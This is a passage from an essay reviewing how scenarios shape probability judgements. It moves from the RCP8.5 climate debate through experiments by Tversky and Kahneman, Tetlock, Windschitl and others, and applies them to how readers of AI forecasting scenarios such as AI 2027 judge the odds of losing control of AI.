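The IPCC (2007) still defined scenarios as plausible descriptions "without ascribed likelihoods". Climate researchers then adopted four new pathways, named after their warming effect in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy and a very large increase in coal use. It was meant as a high-end case, but many researchers used it to show what would happen without climate policy and called it "business as usual". Journalists and policymakers often treated its results as predictions.

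In January 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to present the RCP8.5 emissions scenario as "business as usual". RCP8.5 generally required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, which looked increasingly unlikely. They wanted researchers to use more realistic central scenarios and to assign probabilities. Lawrence and co-authors from RAND and the Dutch research institute Deltares replied in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could give decision-makers false certainty and leave them with costly adjustments if the world developed differently.

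The episode supports Schneider, since people treated a scenario as a forecast even though it had no probability attached. But the label probably caused much of the confusion, because "business as usual" can mean either a future in which governments adopt no new policies or the future people expect. Saying plainly that the pathway was unlikely might have prevented much of this confusion without any numbers. RCP8.5 could still be useful for testing a sea wall, because even lower emissions might warm the climate more than expected.

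Whether planners can ignore an unlikely scenario also depends on what they control. The US Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* points out that very high emissions may become unlikely because the damage leads governments to cut them. A port manager, who has almost no influence on global emissions, may reasonably leave such a future out, but a government deciding whether to cut emissions should keep it in. Otherwise the government would assume strict climate policy in its scenarios and then conclude that strict policy was unnecessary.

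### Which arguments carry over to AI

This last argument applies to AI almost unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI disaster has a 2% chance because people expect governments to require safety tests, and would have a 15% chance without them. A government that cancelled the tests because the risk was only 2% would raise it to 15%. The government needs to know the probability with the tests and the probability without them, while a school or small company with no influence over the rules can plan with the overall figure.

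Schneider's argument also applies to AI, because companies and governments have to make decisions about it whether or not scenarios include probabilities. Writers of AI scenarios have even less reason to leave them out than the IPCC did. The IPCC's emissions scenarios run to 2100, so nobody could check their probabilities for decades, whereas some AI forecasts concern the next year or two. Forecasters can build a track record in that time, at least on technical milestones.

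Climate scenarios are easier to assign probabilities to in one respect, because researchers can use physics to estimate how much warming would follow from a given emissions pathway. They have no comparably tested model for predicting whether a superhuman AI system would obey its developers. The probability of an AI ending therefore rests on judgement about both the technology's progress and its consequences.

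These judgements can be unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median expert date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Changing the wording alone can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years. This instability supports Grubler and Nakicenovic's caution about a single best guess, but it matters less for the threshold method. If better protection against the theft of AI models were worth its cost whenever superhuman AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2028, a government would not need to know where in Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% range the truth lay, and even a sceptic who said 15% should support the policy.

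Robust climate policies often rely on later adjustments. Lempert and Schlesinger's strategies specified which signs would justify changing the rate of emissions cuts. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for AI, such as systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. But seas rise over decades, whereas the most dangerous advances in *AI 2027* take less than a year. A government that waited until more than half of AI research was automated might have no time left to act, so it would need earlier triggers and a response prepared in advance.

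AI scenarios also tend to contain far more specific events than an emissions pathway, so the probability of the whole story falls further below the probability of its ending. Authors who give a probability should therefore attach it to a defined outcome, such as people losing control of AI by 2035, and state the conditions it assumes.

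## Experiments on reading a single scenario

A reader may judge an outcome more likely simply because a story describes it, even if the story's author has given it a lower probability. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether an outcome seems more likely after people imagine it, explain it or read how it could happen. They have mostly worked with students and used texts of a sentence or a paragraph.

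### Imagining an outcome

Early studies found that people who explained a hypothetical event came to think it more likely, supposedly because explaining it made them connect it to causes. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, suspected that imagining the event, without explaining it, might be enough. People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic, and picturing an event once makes it easier to picture again.

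Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. In both experiments some students also explained the event, but explaining it made no difference to their predictions.

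However, imagining a good season had no effect on the students' predictions of the team's record. This is odd, since a team earns its bowl invitation by winning games. Perhaps an invitation is easier to picture than a win-loss record, but that is only a guess. If it is right, someone who reads *AI 2027* might become more confident that China will steal an American model and still expect superintelligence in the same year as before.

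Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had participants imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Afterwards, participants believed more strongly that the event could happen to them. The researchers also had homeowners imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and these homeowners were later more likely to subscribe. The cable result is less relevant to forecasting, because imagining the service may have made it more attractive to homeowners, who could then choose to subscribe. Readers of an AI scenario can't bring about a treaty between the United States and China just by finding the idea attractive.

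### Adding a cause

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in British Columbia to estimate the probability of several events in 1983. Some students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. An earthquake in California is only one way such a flood could happen, so the second event can't be more probable than the first, but the students who judged it gave higher estimates.

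That July, the researchers asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul similar questions. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw only one version of a question. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate without the cause | Average estimate with the cause |
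|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Mentioning the invasion more than tripled the estimate, while mentioning the oil price raised it by about 60%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds little.

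Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in judgements about crime. In one problem, 171 students read about an importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then ranked several conclusions the police might reach. When one option was that the man had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the option said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive or cause tends to raise an event's judged probability if it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and is not obvious.

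A good scenario writer looks for causes of this kind. The effect should therefore be larger for a reader who has never thought about how an AI company could lose control of its systems than for a safety researcher who thinks about it every day.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened. In an invented example, an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension of relations 30% of the time, so the probability of both is 0.3%. A forecaster who starts from 30% and adjusts downwards may stop well before 0.3%.

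Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour plans over the many ways they can fail. In the ten-step story with each step 90% likely, the plan had a 35% chance of success, but the chance that it would first fail at any particular step was never more than 10%. A reader who compares the chance of success with the chance of each failure separately will wrongly conclude that the plan is more likely to succeed than fail.

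### Did people misread the question?

A common objection is that people understood the question differently from the researchers. Someone who sees "suspension of relations" next to "invasion and suspension of relations" might take the shorter phrase to mean a suspension without an invasion. This can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each forecaster saw only one version.

The forecasters might instead have read "invasion and suspension" as "suspension if there is an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman tested this reading with a different problem, asking students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second percentage than for the first. These students' estimates of the second percentage averaged 45%. Another group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had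 had a heart attack, averaged 59%. Most of the students who made the error were therefore probably not just answering the conditional question, although the average doesn't rule out that some were.

The researchers also designed a bet that did not use the words "probability" or "and". Students chose a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it.

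A more serious objection is that the longer description contained useful information. A forecaster asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, and it would have been reasonable to give a higher estimate once the question mentioned one. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that you can't tell from the gap between two estimates which one is wrong.

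This objection matters for AI scenarios. Suppose a reader thought AI had a 5% chance of escaping human control, then raised that to 15% after reading a story about it. A good story may have swayed the reader, or it may have revealed a danger they had underestimated. The experiments don't show that 5% was the better figure. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. The reader would clearly be mistaken, though, to give the whole story a higher probability than its ending.

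Small changes to a question can make this mistake much rarer. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, instead of asking for a percentage, the share of students who made the error fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before judging how many were over 55 and had had heart attacks. Readers of an AI scenario could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures people lose control of AI, in how many China steals an American model, and in how many both happen. This might work less well, because possible futures are harder to picture than men in a survey.

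### Splitting an outcome into parts

Support theory explains why the description of an event affects its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler proposed it in *Support Theory* (1994). They assume that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than an alternative B is:

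P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Unpacking a description means splitting it into named parts. If the parts A₁ to Aₙ cannot happen together and cover everything included in A, the theory holds that naming them cannot reduce the total support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂) + … + s(Aₙ)

The central claim about judged probabilities follows when people judge each part separately:

P(A) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

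In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability however it is described. People often judge it more likely when the description lists its parts, because a general description does not bring them all to mind. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes".

Suppose a reader is judging whether AI will cause a major blackout by 2030. In this invented example, the reader gives the blackout a support of 20 and "no blackout" a support of 80, and so judges the chance of a blackout to be 20%. An author then splits the blackout into three parts by cause, and the reader gives a support of 12 to an attack by hackers, 10 to a faulty control system and 8 to anything else. These add up to 30, while "no blackout" stays at 80, so the judged probability rises to 30/110, or 27%.

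If the reader judges each cause separately, the total may be higher still. "No blackout caused by hackers" includes blackouts with other causes, but the reader may give these little thought, so its support might be only 85. The probability of a blackout caused by hackers would then be 12/(12 + 85), or about 12%. If the alternative to each of the other two causes also has a support of 85, the three probabilities add up to about 31%.

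Unpacking the alternative to an outcome into specific possibilities lowers the probability people assign to that outcome. A long story about an AI takeover describes one outcome in detail and leaves the alternatives vague. Listing ways that developers might notice the problem, governments might intervene or progress might stall should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the probability of a takeover.

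Support theory predicts only that the parts together will seem at least as likely as the whole. The forecasters in Istanbul went further and gave a higher probability to a single part, an invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations, than to a suspension for any reason.

### Experts who imagined too many futures

If unpacking raises the probability people give to every outcome, the total may exceed 100%. This happened when the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts. According to a summary of his results (Econlib, 2006), the experts imagined various futures for the Japanese economy and various ways Canada might break up. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%.

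An expert whose probabilities added up to 1.58 could divide each one by that total, which would turn 30% into 19%. The probabilities would then add up to 1, but they would not match the expert's original estimates if the exercise had inflated some more than others. Tetlock thought that vivid images and plausible plots made it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind.

The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is partly a result of the choice of subject. Canada did not break up, so making its break-up seem likelier could only make the forecasts worse. The same exercise might have improved forecasts about a country that did break up.

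The people most affected were specialists in the subject whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", meaning open-minded experts. "Hedgehogs" rely on one big theory, and in most of Tetlock's research they forecast less well than foxes. In this exercise, hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the strange futures, whereas foxes who knew the country well could probably think of a reason to take each one seriously.

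It would be worrying if this also applied to AI, since most scenario writers want open-minded specialists as readers. But Tetlock's experts worked through many futures and gave too much probability to all of them, while the reader of a single story sees one future in detail and may become too confident in it.

Econlib concludes that scenario consultants are overconfident about their own method. Two exercises are too few to condemn every use of scenarios, and some training seems to help. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a later forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year. Some learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios, which included checking that the probabilities of all options added up to 100%. Collins calls this training a rare case where teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

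### When a story comes with a number

Authors might state a probability to prevent these errors. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, tested how people react to a stated probability when it comes with reasons. They asked 126 students to imagine that they needed an operation on a duct leading to the gall bladder. A doctor described five relevant facts, such as the size of the patient's veins, and then said "given all these factors" the operation had a 10% or a 20% chance of failure. Half the students read four encouraging facts and one discouraging one, and the other half read the reverse.

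On a nine-point scale of optimism, students who read mostly encouraging facts averaged 6.9, and those who read mostly discouraging facts averaged 5.7. The facts should not have mattered, since the doctor had already taken them into account. Doubling the chance of failure from 10% to 20% lowered the average by only about half a point. Students who were told the chance was 20% and read encouraging facts were slightly more optimistic than students who were told it was 10% and read discouraging facts, although this difference was not statistically significant.

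In a second experiment, with 240 students and a 15% chance of failure, 98% remembered the figure correctly, but the facts still changed their optimism by about as much as before. The effect was therefore not simply due to students overlooking the number. A third experiment kept the chance of failure at 30% and varied the number of possible complications. Students who read about three complications were less optimistic than those who read about one, but did not report more worry.

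Flugstad and Windschitl think the students accepted the doctor's number but used the facts to decide whether 15% or 30% was reassuring. If so, an author who gives a story a 10% chance and then spends thirty pages on why AI might take over could alarm readers more than the number alone would. Flugstad and Windschitl advise experts to think carefully before giving reasons on only one side. The author of an AI scenario could follow this advice by explaining both why the probability is as high as 10% and why it is not 30%.

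These experiments measured students' optimism about a hypothetical operation rather than their judgments of probability. Flugstad and Windschitl also describe an earlier experiment that came closer to measuring probability. Participants read about a traveller whose doctor gave her a 30% chance of catching a disease related to malaria. On a scale without numbers, they were more certain that she would catch it if she was going to India than if she was going to Hawaii.

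In all these experiments, the text around the number was a set of facts or a place name rather than a full story. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (2024) compared a story with a bulleted list. Both described an invented drug, BenoZenad, and gave the same rates of blindness, 2% with BenoZenad and 0.5% with another drug. People who read the story rated the drug's benefits the same as those who read the list, but they rated its risks higher and were less willing to license it. They did not find the story more persuasive, so readers may not notice this kind of influence.

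The storytelling may not have caused the difference, however. The story described blindness as one of "the most common serious side effects", whereas the list mentioned only that the trial had recorded a significant difference in risk. The word "common" alone could have made 2% sound larger.

### Likelier or more worrying?

A reader who is more worried after a story may think that the outcome is more likely, or that it would be worse than they had realised. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of medical information, describes a vaccination study in which stories lowered readers' estimates of the chance of harm but raised their estimates of how severe it would be. The stories also affected people's intentions to get vaccinated, even after the researchers controlled for how risky people thought the vaccine was.

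A researcher who asks only about "risk" or "concern" can't tell whether a scenario changed how likely readers think an outcome is or how bad they think it would be. Suppose someone gives an AI takeover a 10% chance both before and after reading a scenario, but now thinks it would be twice as bad. The expected harm has doubled, just as it would have if the probability had risen to 20%. This reader may reasonably support stricter rules even though their forecast hasn't changed.

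Other vaccine studies are harder to interpret because they measured perceived risk as a whole. In an experiment in *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*, perceived risk rose with the number of stories that reported a bad reaction. That number explained about 12% of the variation in people's answers. Readers may have treated the stories as a rough sample of what happens to patients, which would be partly reasonable, but they would have no such reason to treat one invented story about AI as a sample.

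Written stories may also have less influence than these examples suggest. *Vaccine communication*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of stories about health that found a small effect overall. Audio and video stories changed attitudes and behaviour, but printed ones had no significant effect. But the review also describes an experiment on HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, in which a story combined with statistics made people feel more susceptible than either did alone. An AI scenario with charts and probabilities is more like this combination than like a patient's anecdote.

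### From a paragraph to a long scenario

A published AI scenario may take an hour or more to read and contain hundreds of events, so its effect could be larger or smaller than that of a sentence about Poland. Each added detail may supply a cause the reader had not thought of, but it may also strike the reader as unbelievable. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when the details clashed, as in the description of a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby. Someone who finds the committee vote in *AI 2027* absurd might finish the scenario thinking a takeover is less likely than they did before.

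The size of the effect in Istanbul can't carry over directly either, because those forecasters started from probabilities well below 1%, which had room to triple. A reader who gives an AI takeover a 40% chance can't triple that estimate, and has probably already thought of several ways a takeover could happen.

Readers of a long scenario choose to read it, and many check its footnotes or argue about it with others, whereas participants in the experiments read what the researchers gave them and usually answered straight away. Checking and arguing could correct a mistaken impression, but a vivid story may make people less critical. *Narrative visualizations* (2025) cites a study in which people were less likely to notice flawed conclusions in science news reports when the reports included an anecdote.

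The same paper notes that anecdotes often lose their force after people have seen many of them. A reader's first AI takeover story might therefore change their estimate far more than their tenth. Even that first change might fade before the reader next has to make a decision about AI, and an experiment that ends a few minutes after the reading cannot measure whether it does.

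## Experiments on seeing several scenarios together

Authors often add a second scenario to stop readers from treating the first as a prediction, as the *AI 2027* team did. In experiments, however, a second scenario has sometimes made people's forecasts more extreme and increased their confidence. The number of scenarios may also affect how likely each one seems, regardless of their content.

### A worst case beside a best case

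Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, ran two experiments in which people forecast the demand for products and the level of a stock market index. Participants had to assume that a best-case or a worst-case scenario would come true. Some saw only that scenario, while others also saw the opposite one. Those who saw both showed a contrast effect, giving higher forecasts for the best case and lower forecasts for the worst case than those who saw only one.

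Goodwin and colleagues argue that people should judge each scenario separately, as its own possible world. Suppose a planner expects to sell 150 phones a month if three competitors launch new models, and 250 if none does. The forecast of 150 depends on how many customers the competitors would win. Reading a scenario in which none launches provides no evidence about that number, so it shouldn't change the forecast.

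One could object that the second scenario may contain useful information. If the worst case describes a "severe" fall in sales and the best case then describes sales doubling within a year, a reader might reasonably conclude that the market is volatile and that a severe fall would be larger than they had assumed. This objection is strongest when the scenarios are vague, since a worst case that specified a 30% fall would leave much less to interpret.

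Scenarios in this line of research can be quite vague. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) describes a later study in which 118 people saw charts of past demand for mobile phones, a model's forecast for the next period and either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario. Demand for one phone had levelled off at a little over 200 units, and the model's forecast was 222. The worst-case scenario warned of a severe and possibly "very drastic" downturn but gave no figure. The strength of the wording significantly affected people's forecasts. Each participant then agreed on a joint forecast with someone who had read the opposite scenario. The effect of strong optimistic wording on the joint forecast depended on how strong the pessimistic wording was.

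The contrast effect concerns what people expect within a scenario, so it doesn't show that they would consider a bad ending more likely after reading a good one. It is more relevant to how much readers think the outcome of a branching AI story depends on the branch. In an earlier invented example, people kept control of AI 10% of the time after a vote to continue and 40% of the time after a vote to slow down. A reader who would give those estimates after seeing only one ending might give 5% and 55% after seeing both. The apparent benefit of slowing down would then grow from 30 to 50 percentage points without any new evidence.

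Researchers could test for this by showing each ending to a different group of readers. A single reader can at least write down an estimate after the first ending, before reading the second.

### Wider ranges and greater confidence

Participants in the experiments by Goodwin and colleagues were also more confident in their forecast for a given scenario when they had seen its opposite. Many organisations, however, write several scenarios partly to prevent overconfidence in any single forecast.

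In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then made forecasts for the next fifty years on topics including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Reading any scenario raised their confidence, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not lower it compared with reading one.

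Experiments that Schoemaker published in 1993 seem to point the other way. Business students chose strategic issues of their own and estimated quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, with a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, interpret this as a fall in confidence and suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement. Schoemaker had no control group, so the ranges might have widened simply because the students had thought about the question for longer. The business students also knew more about their subjects than the undergraduates did about the population of the world in fifty years. (In Phadnis and colleagues' own experiments with transport experts, average confidence neither rose nor fell.)

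The two results may also conflict less than they appear to, because a wide range is not the same as low confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty about the possible values, but conflicting scenarios did not reduce their confidence. Someone who has read two stories about crime in Chicago may see more ways the murder rate could develop and feel better informed about it.

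That combination is understandable, but it is inconsistent if the confidence concerns a single figure. Suppose a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve and their 90% range extends 10 points either side of their best estimate. The truth has about a 59% chance of lying within 5 points of that estimate. If the range doubles, the chance falls to about 32%. A reader who widens the range should therefore be less confident in the best estimate.

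Researchers studying AI scenarios could reach opposite conclusions depending on which question they ask. After reading a pair of scenarios, people might report more confidence in their date for superintelligence, which would suggest they had become more dogmatic, yet also give a wider range between the earliest and latest dates they consider realistic, which would suggest they had become more open-minded.

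Wider ranges would usually be better. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) note that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time, and found that information technology professionals were about as overconfident as students. If the errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred correctly, the ranges would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain the true value 90% of the time.

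Schoemaker suggests that scenarios help by using one bias to counteract another. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story seem more probable than it is, which may lead planners to take an extreme outcome seriously and widen a range that was too narrow. This is plausible but hard to confirm from Schoemaker's results, which come from separate experiments on people's ranges and on the coherence of their beliefs.

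The contrast effect might improve ranges by a similar accident. If the phone planner's forecasts moved from 150 and 250 to 130 and 270, the range would widen from 100 to 140, which could make it more realistic. But each forecast would be a worse guide to its own scenario. A company that used 130 to decide how many phones to make in a downturn would make too few.

### Counting the endings

The number of scenarios may influence how likely a reader judges each one to be. People's probability estimates tend to drift toward equal shares, an effect called partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in 2005 that this happens because people start by dividing the probability equally among the options in front of them, then adjust too little for what they know.

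A simple formula describes the result. Let w be the weight a reader gives to equal shares, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

judged probability = w × equal share + (1 − w) × reader's own view

With one good and one bad ending, the equal share of the bad outcome is 50%. If the author adds a second bad ending, two of the three endings are bad and the share rises to 67%. The table below shows how this would affect two readers who give the equal share a weight of 0.5. One would otherwise give a bad outcome a 20% chance, and the other 80%.

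| Endings in the set | Equal share of bad outcomes | Reader who would say 20% | Reader who would say 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| One good, two bad | 67% | 43% | 73% |
| Two good, one bad | 33% | 27% | 57% |

The same pair of endings would make the optimist more worried and the pessimist less worried. A study that reported only the average change might show no effect, even though both readers had moved 15 points. An author could also lower the bad outcome's share to 33% by listing "something else" as a third option.

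Readers of AI scenarios may lean toward giving each ending an equal share of the probability, but this is a hypothesis. People who have followed the subject for years may give equal shares almost no weight, and a fifty-page story is a different kind of option from a line on a questionnaire. If the hypothesis is right, comparable scenarios could leave readers with very different impressions. People lose control of AI in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, while loss of control is the main event in only one of the ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations. Equal shares would give loss of control a probability of 50% in the first case and 10% in the second, although neither team meant its number of endings as an estimate.

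A second bad ending could also raise a reader's estimate by reminding them of a danger they had forgotten, an effect called unpacking. To separate the two explanations, researchers could split the bad ending without introducing a new danger, for example into "people lose control before 2035" and "people lose control in 2035 or later". If the total still rose, the number of options would be the more likely cause.

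Some people deliberately give each forecast equal weight. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) describes someone whose three weather apps put the chance of rain at 60%, 30% and 25%. Under the principle of indifference, a person with no reason to trust one app over another treats them as equally likely to be right and averages them, which gives about 38%. Critics reply that having no reason to rank the forecasts doesn't justify treating them as equally good. The result also depends on how many forecasts are available. If a fourth app copied the first, the average would rise to 44%.

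### One strong rival or several weak ones

Dividing the bad outcomes into several less likely ones can also make a good outcome feel more likely. Someone who holds 3 of the 10 tickets in a raffle has a 30% chance of winning whether one other person holds the remaining seven or seven people hold one each, but people feel more certain of winning against the seven. Windschitl and Wells named this pattern and studied it in six experiments in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (1998).

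In one experiment, participants imagined a charity party at which six guests, themselves included, had found 88 raffle tickets. Each participant held 21 tickets. In one version the other guests held between 12 and 15 each, and in the other a guest called Mary held 52 and the rest had only a few. Ninety-six people rated their chance of winning in words, which the researchers scored from 0 (impossible) to 10 (certain). The average was 6.1 when the other tickets were spread evenly and 5.3 when Mary had most of them.

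Another 96 people estimated their chance of winning as a percentage. Their estimates averaged 33% with the even spread and 31% with Mary's 52 tickets, which was not a significant difference. The correct answer was 24% in both versions.

According to Windschitl and Wells, people compare their own tickets with the total when they calculate, but mostly with their strongest rival's when they go by feeling. That is why 21 tickets look good against 15 but poor against 52. Some participants might have added up the tickets wrongly, but that can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared with numbers as small as two and seven.

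The distribution of the other tickets also affected how concerned people felt and what they chose. In one study, participants could hold one ticket in either of two 25-ticket raffles. Everyone in the first raffle had one ticket, while one player in the second had seven. Most people preferred the first, although their chance of winning was 4% in both.

Asking people for a number seems to prompt them to calculate. *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases* (Windschitl and Krizan, 2005) found that participants in similar raffles relied more on comparison with other players when they answered on a scale without numbers or under time pressure. Showing the tickets as bars instead of numbers had no reliable effect.

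An author who assigns probabilities to AI scenarios could produce the same effect. Suppose the good ending has a 30% chance, and the author describes the other 70% either as one AI takeover or as seven different disasters with a 10% chance each. Readers of the second version would probably still put the good ending at 30% if asked, but they might feel more hopeful because it is three times as likely as any single disaster.

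If the author gives no probabilities, the same split could have the opposite effect. The good ending would be one of eight options instead of one of two, so its equal share would fall from 50% to 12.5%, and partition dependence would make it seem less likely. The effect of adding bad endings may therefore depend on whether the author gives numbers. A survey about AI risk might miss part of this effect if it asked only for percentages or only for words such as "likely".

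### Averaging the forecasts or preparing for the worst

The raffle players knew exactly how many tickets everyone held. People who read several AI forecasts are more like the person with three weather apps, because the forecasters disagree about the odds. Sarma and colleagues tested how people make decisions when forecasts disagree. Participants imagined working for the Red Cross in Peru, where alpacas can die on freezing nights. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000. Blankets were therefore worth sending once the chance of a freezing night reached 20%, since 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

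In the first experiment, 156 people made decisions for 18 nights with one forecast each, and then for 12 nights with several forecasts. On those 12 nights, about half of the participants saw seven forecasts as separate curves, spread fairly evenly from coldest to warmest. The others saw a band that showed only the outer limits. The researchers assumed that people combined the highest and lowest chances of frost, and estimated the weight γ that they gave to the more reassuring one:

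chance of frost used = γ × lowest forecast + (1 − γ) × highest forecast

A person who looked only at the worst forecast would have a γ of 0, and a person who took the midpoint would have a γ of 0.5. The average participant had a γ of 0.26 with separate curves and 0.23 with the band. People gave the worst forecast about three times as much weight as the best, and seeing the forecasts in between made almost no difference.

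On one of the nights, the seven forecasts put the chance of frost at 50%, 41%, 30%, 24%, 17%, 10% and 7%. Their average is 26%, but a γ of 0.26 gives 39%. The average participant sent the alpacas blankets only when the chance of frost reached about 31%, although doing so was worthwhile from 20%. At that threshold, someone who averaged the forecasts would not have sent blankets that night, but someone who leaned toward the worst forecast would have. Leaning toward the worst forecast therefore partly made up for the participants' overly high threshold.

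The typical decision leaned toward the worst case, but people reported different strategies. Of the 80 people who saw separate curves, 23 said they had used the middle or average forecast, 20 had used the worst, and ten had gone with the majority. The instructions for this group mistakenly described the agencies as "equally reliable", which might have encouraged averaging, but a further experiment with 99 people found that this wording made practically no difference.

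People behaved differently when most of the forecasts agreed. In an experiment with 142 participants, each set contained 19 similar forecasts and one outlier. When the 19 were at the cold end, γ fell to 0.14, so people almost ignored the one reassuring forecast. When the 19 were at the warm end and the outlier was alarming, γ rose to 0.64. It would have been about 0.85 if participants had ignored the alarming forecast and averaged the rest. An estimated 39% of people in this group had a γ above 0.8, meaning they dismissed the warning, and 31% had one below 0.5, meaning they gave it more weight than the most reassuring forecast.

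Following the majority is sensible if the forecasters worked independently. But AI forecasters often read and advise one another. For example, two *AI 2027* authors commented on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Nineteen similar scenarios might therefore provide little more evidence than three or four, and the outlier might come from the only team that started from different assumptions.

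Giving extra weight to the worst forecast is not necessarily a mistake either. Some decision theorists recommend choosing the action with the best expected result under the least favourable forecast, a rule called maximin expected utility. A participant could follow this rule and send blankets without believing that the coldest forecast was the most likely to be right. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people act on conflicting forecasts than of which ones they believe. Similarly, a reader might support AI safety rules after seeing one frightening forecast among several, and still think it is probably wrong.

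Scenarios also differ from forecasts in how readers can combine them. The seven agencies all estimated the chance of frost on the same night, so the average of their forecasts is also an estimate of that chance. The two endings of *AI 2027* cannot both happen, so a reader has to decide how likely each one is before averaging them.

The order of forecasts may matter if people stop before seeing them all. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues had 192 people decide whether to shut off a power line that could start a wildfire if high winds brought it down. Participants began with one wind forecast and could add up to 19 more. When extra forecasts were free, they usually looked at five or six in total, and the order hardly affected their decisions. When each extra forecast cost one cent, people were much more likely to decide after the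 first one, and they made worse decisions if that forecast was the highest or lowest of the set.

A charge of one cent was enough to discourage people from looking further, though they were online workers earning a few dollars for the task and faced no real danger if they guessed wrong. Reading a second AI scenario takes far more time than looking at another line on a graph. Someone who reads only the race ending of *AI 2027* sees one extreme outcome, without the slowdown ending to correct that impression. Authors who rely on a second ending to show their uncertainty would reach more of these readers by briefly describing both endings, with their probabilities, before the story splits.

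## Experiments on decisions made with scenarios

A scenario can distort a reader's forecast and still improve a decision, for example by drawing attention to a danger the reader would have ignored. Researchers have rarely tested this. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues note in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023) that planners have at least 23 methods for creating scenarios, but few have been tested. Before publishing their own experiments in 2014, Phadnis and colleagues searched for earlier experiments on managers' judgement and found only three, all of which used students as participants.

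### Transport experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that wanted to know what roads, railways, ports and other freight infrastructure they would need over the next 30 years. The agencies invited experts, including freight company owners, transport executives and government planners. Because the agencies intended to use the results, the researchers could not set up a control group that saw no scenarios.

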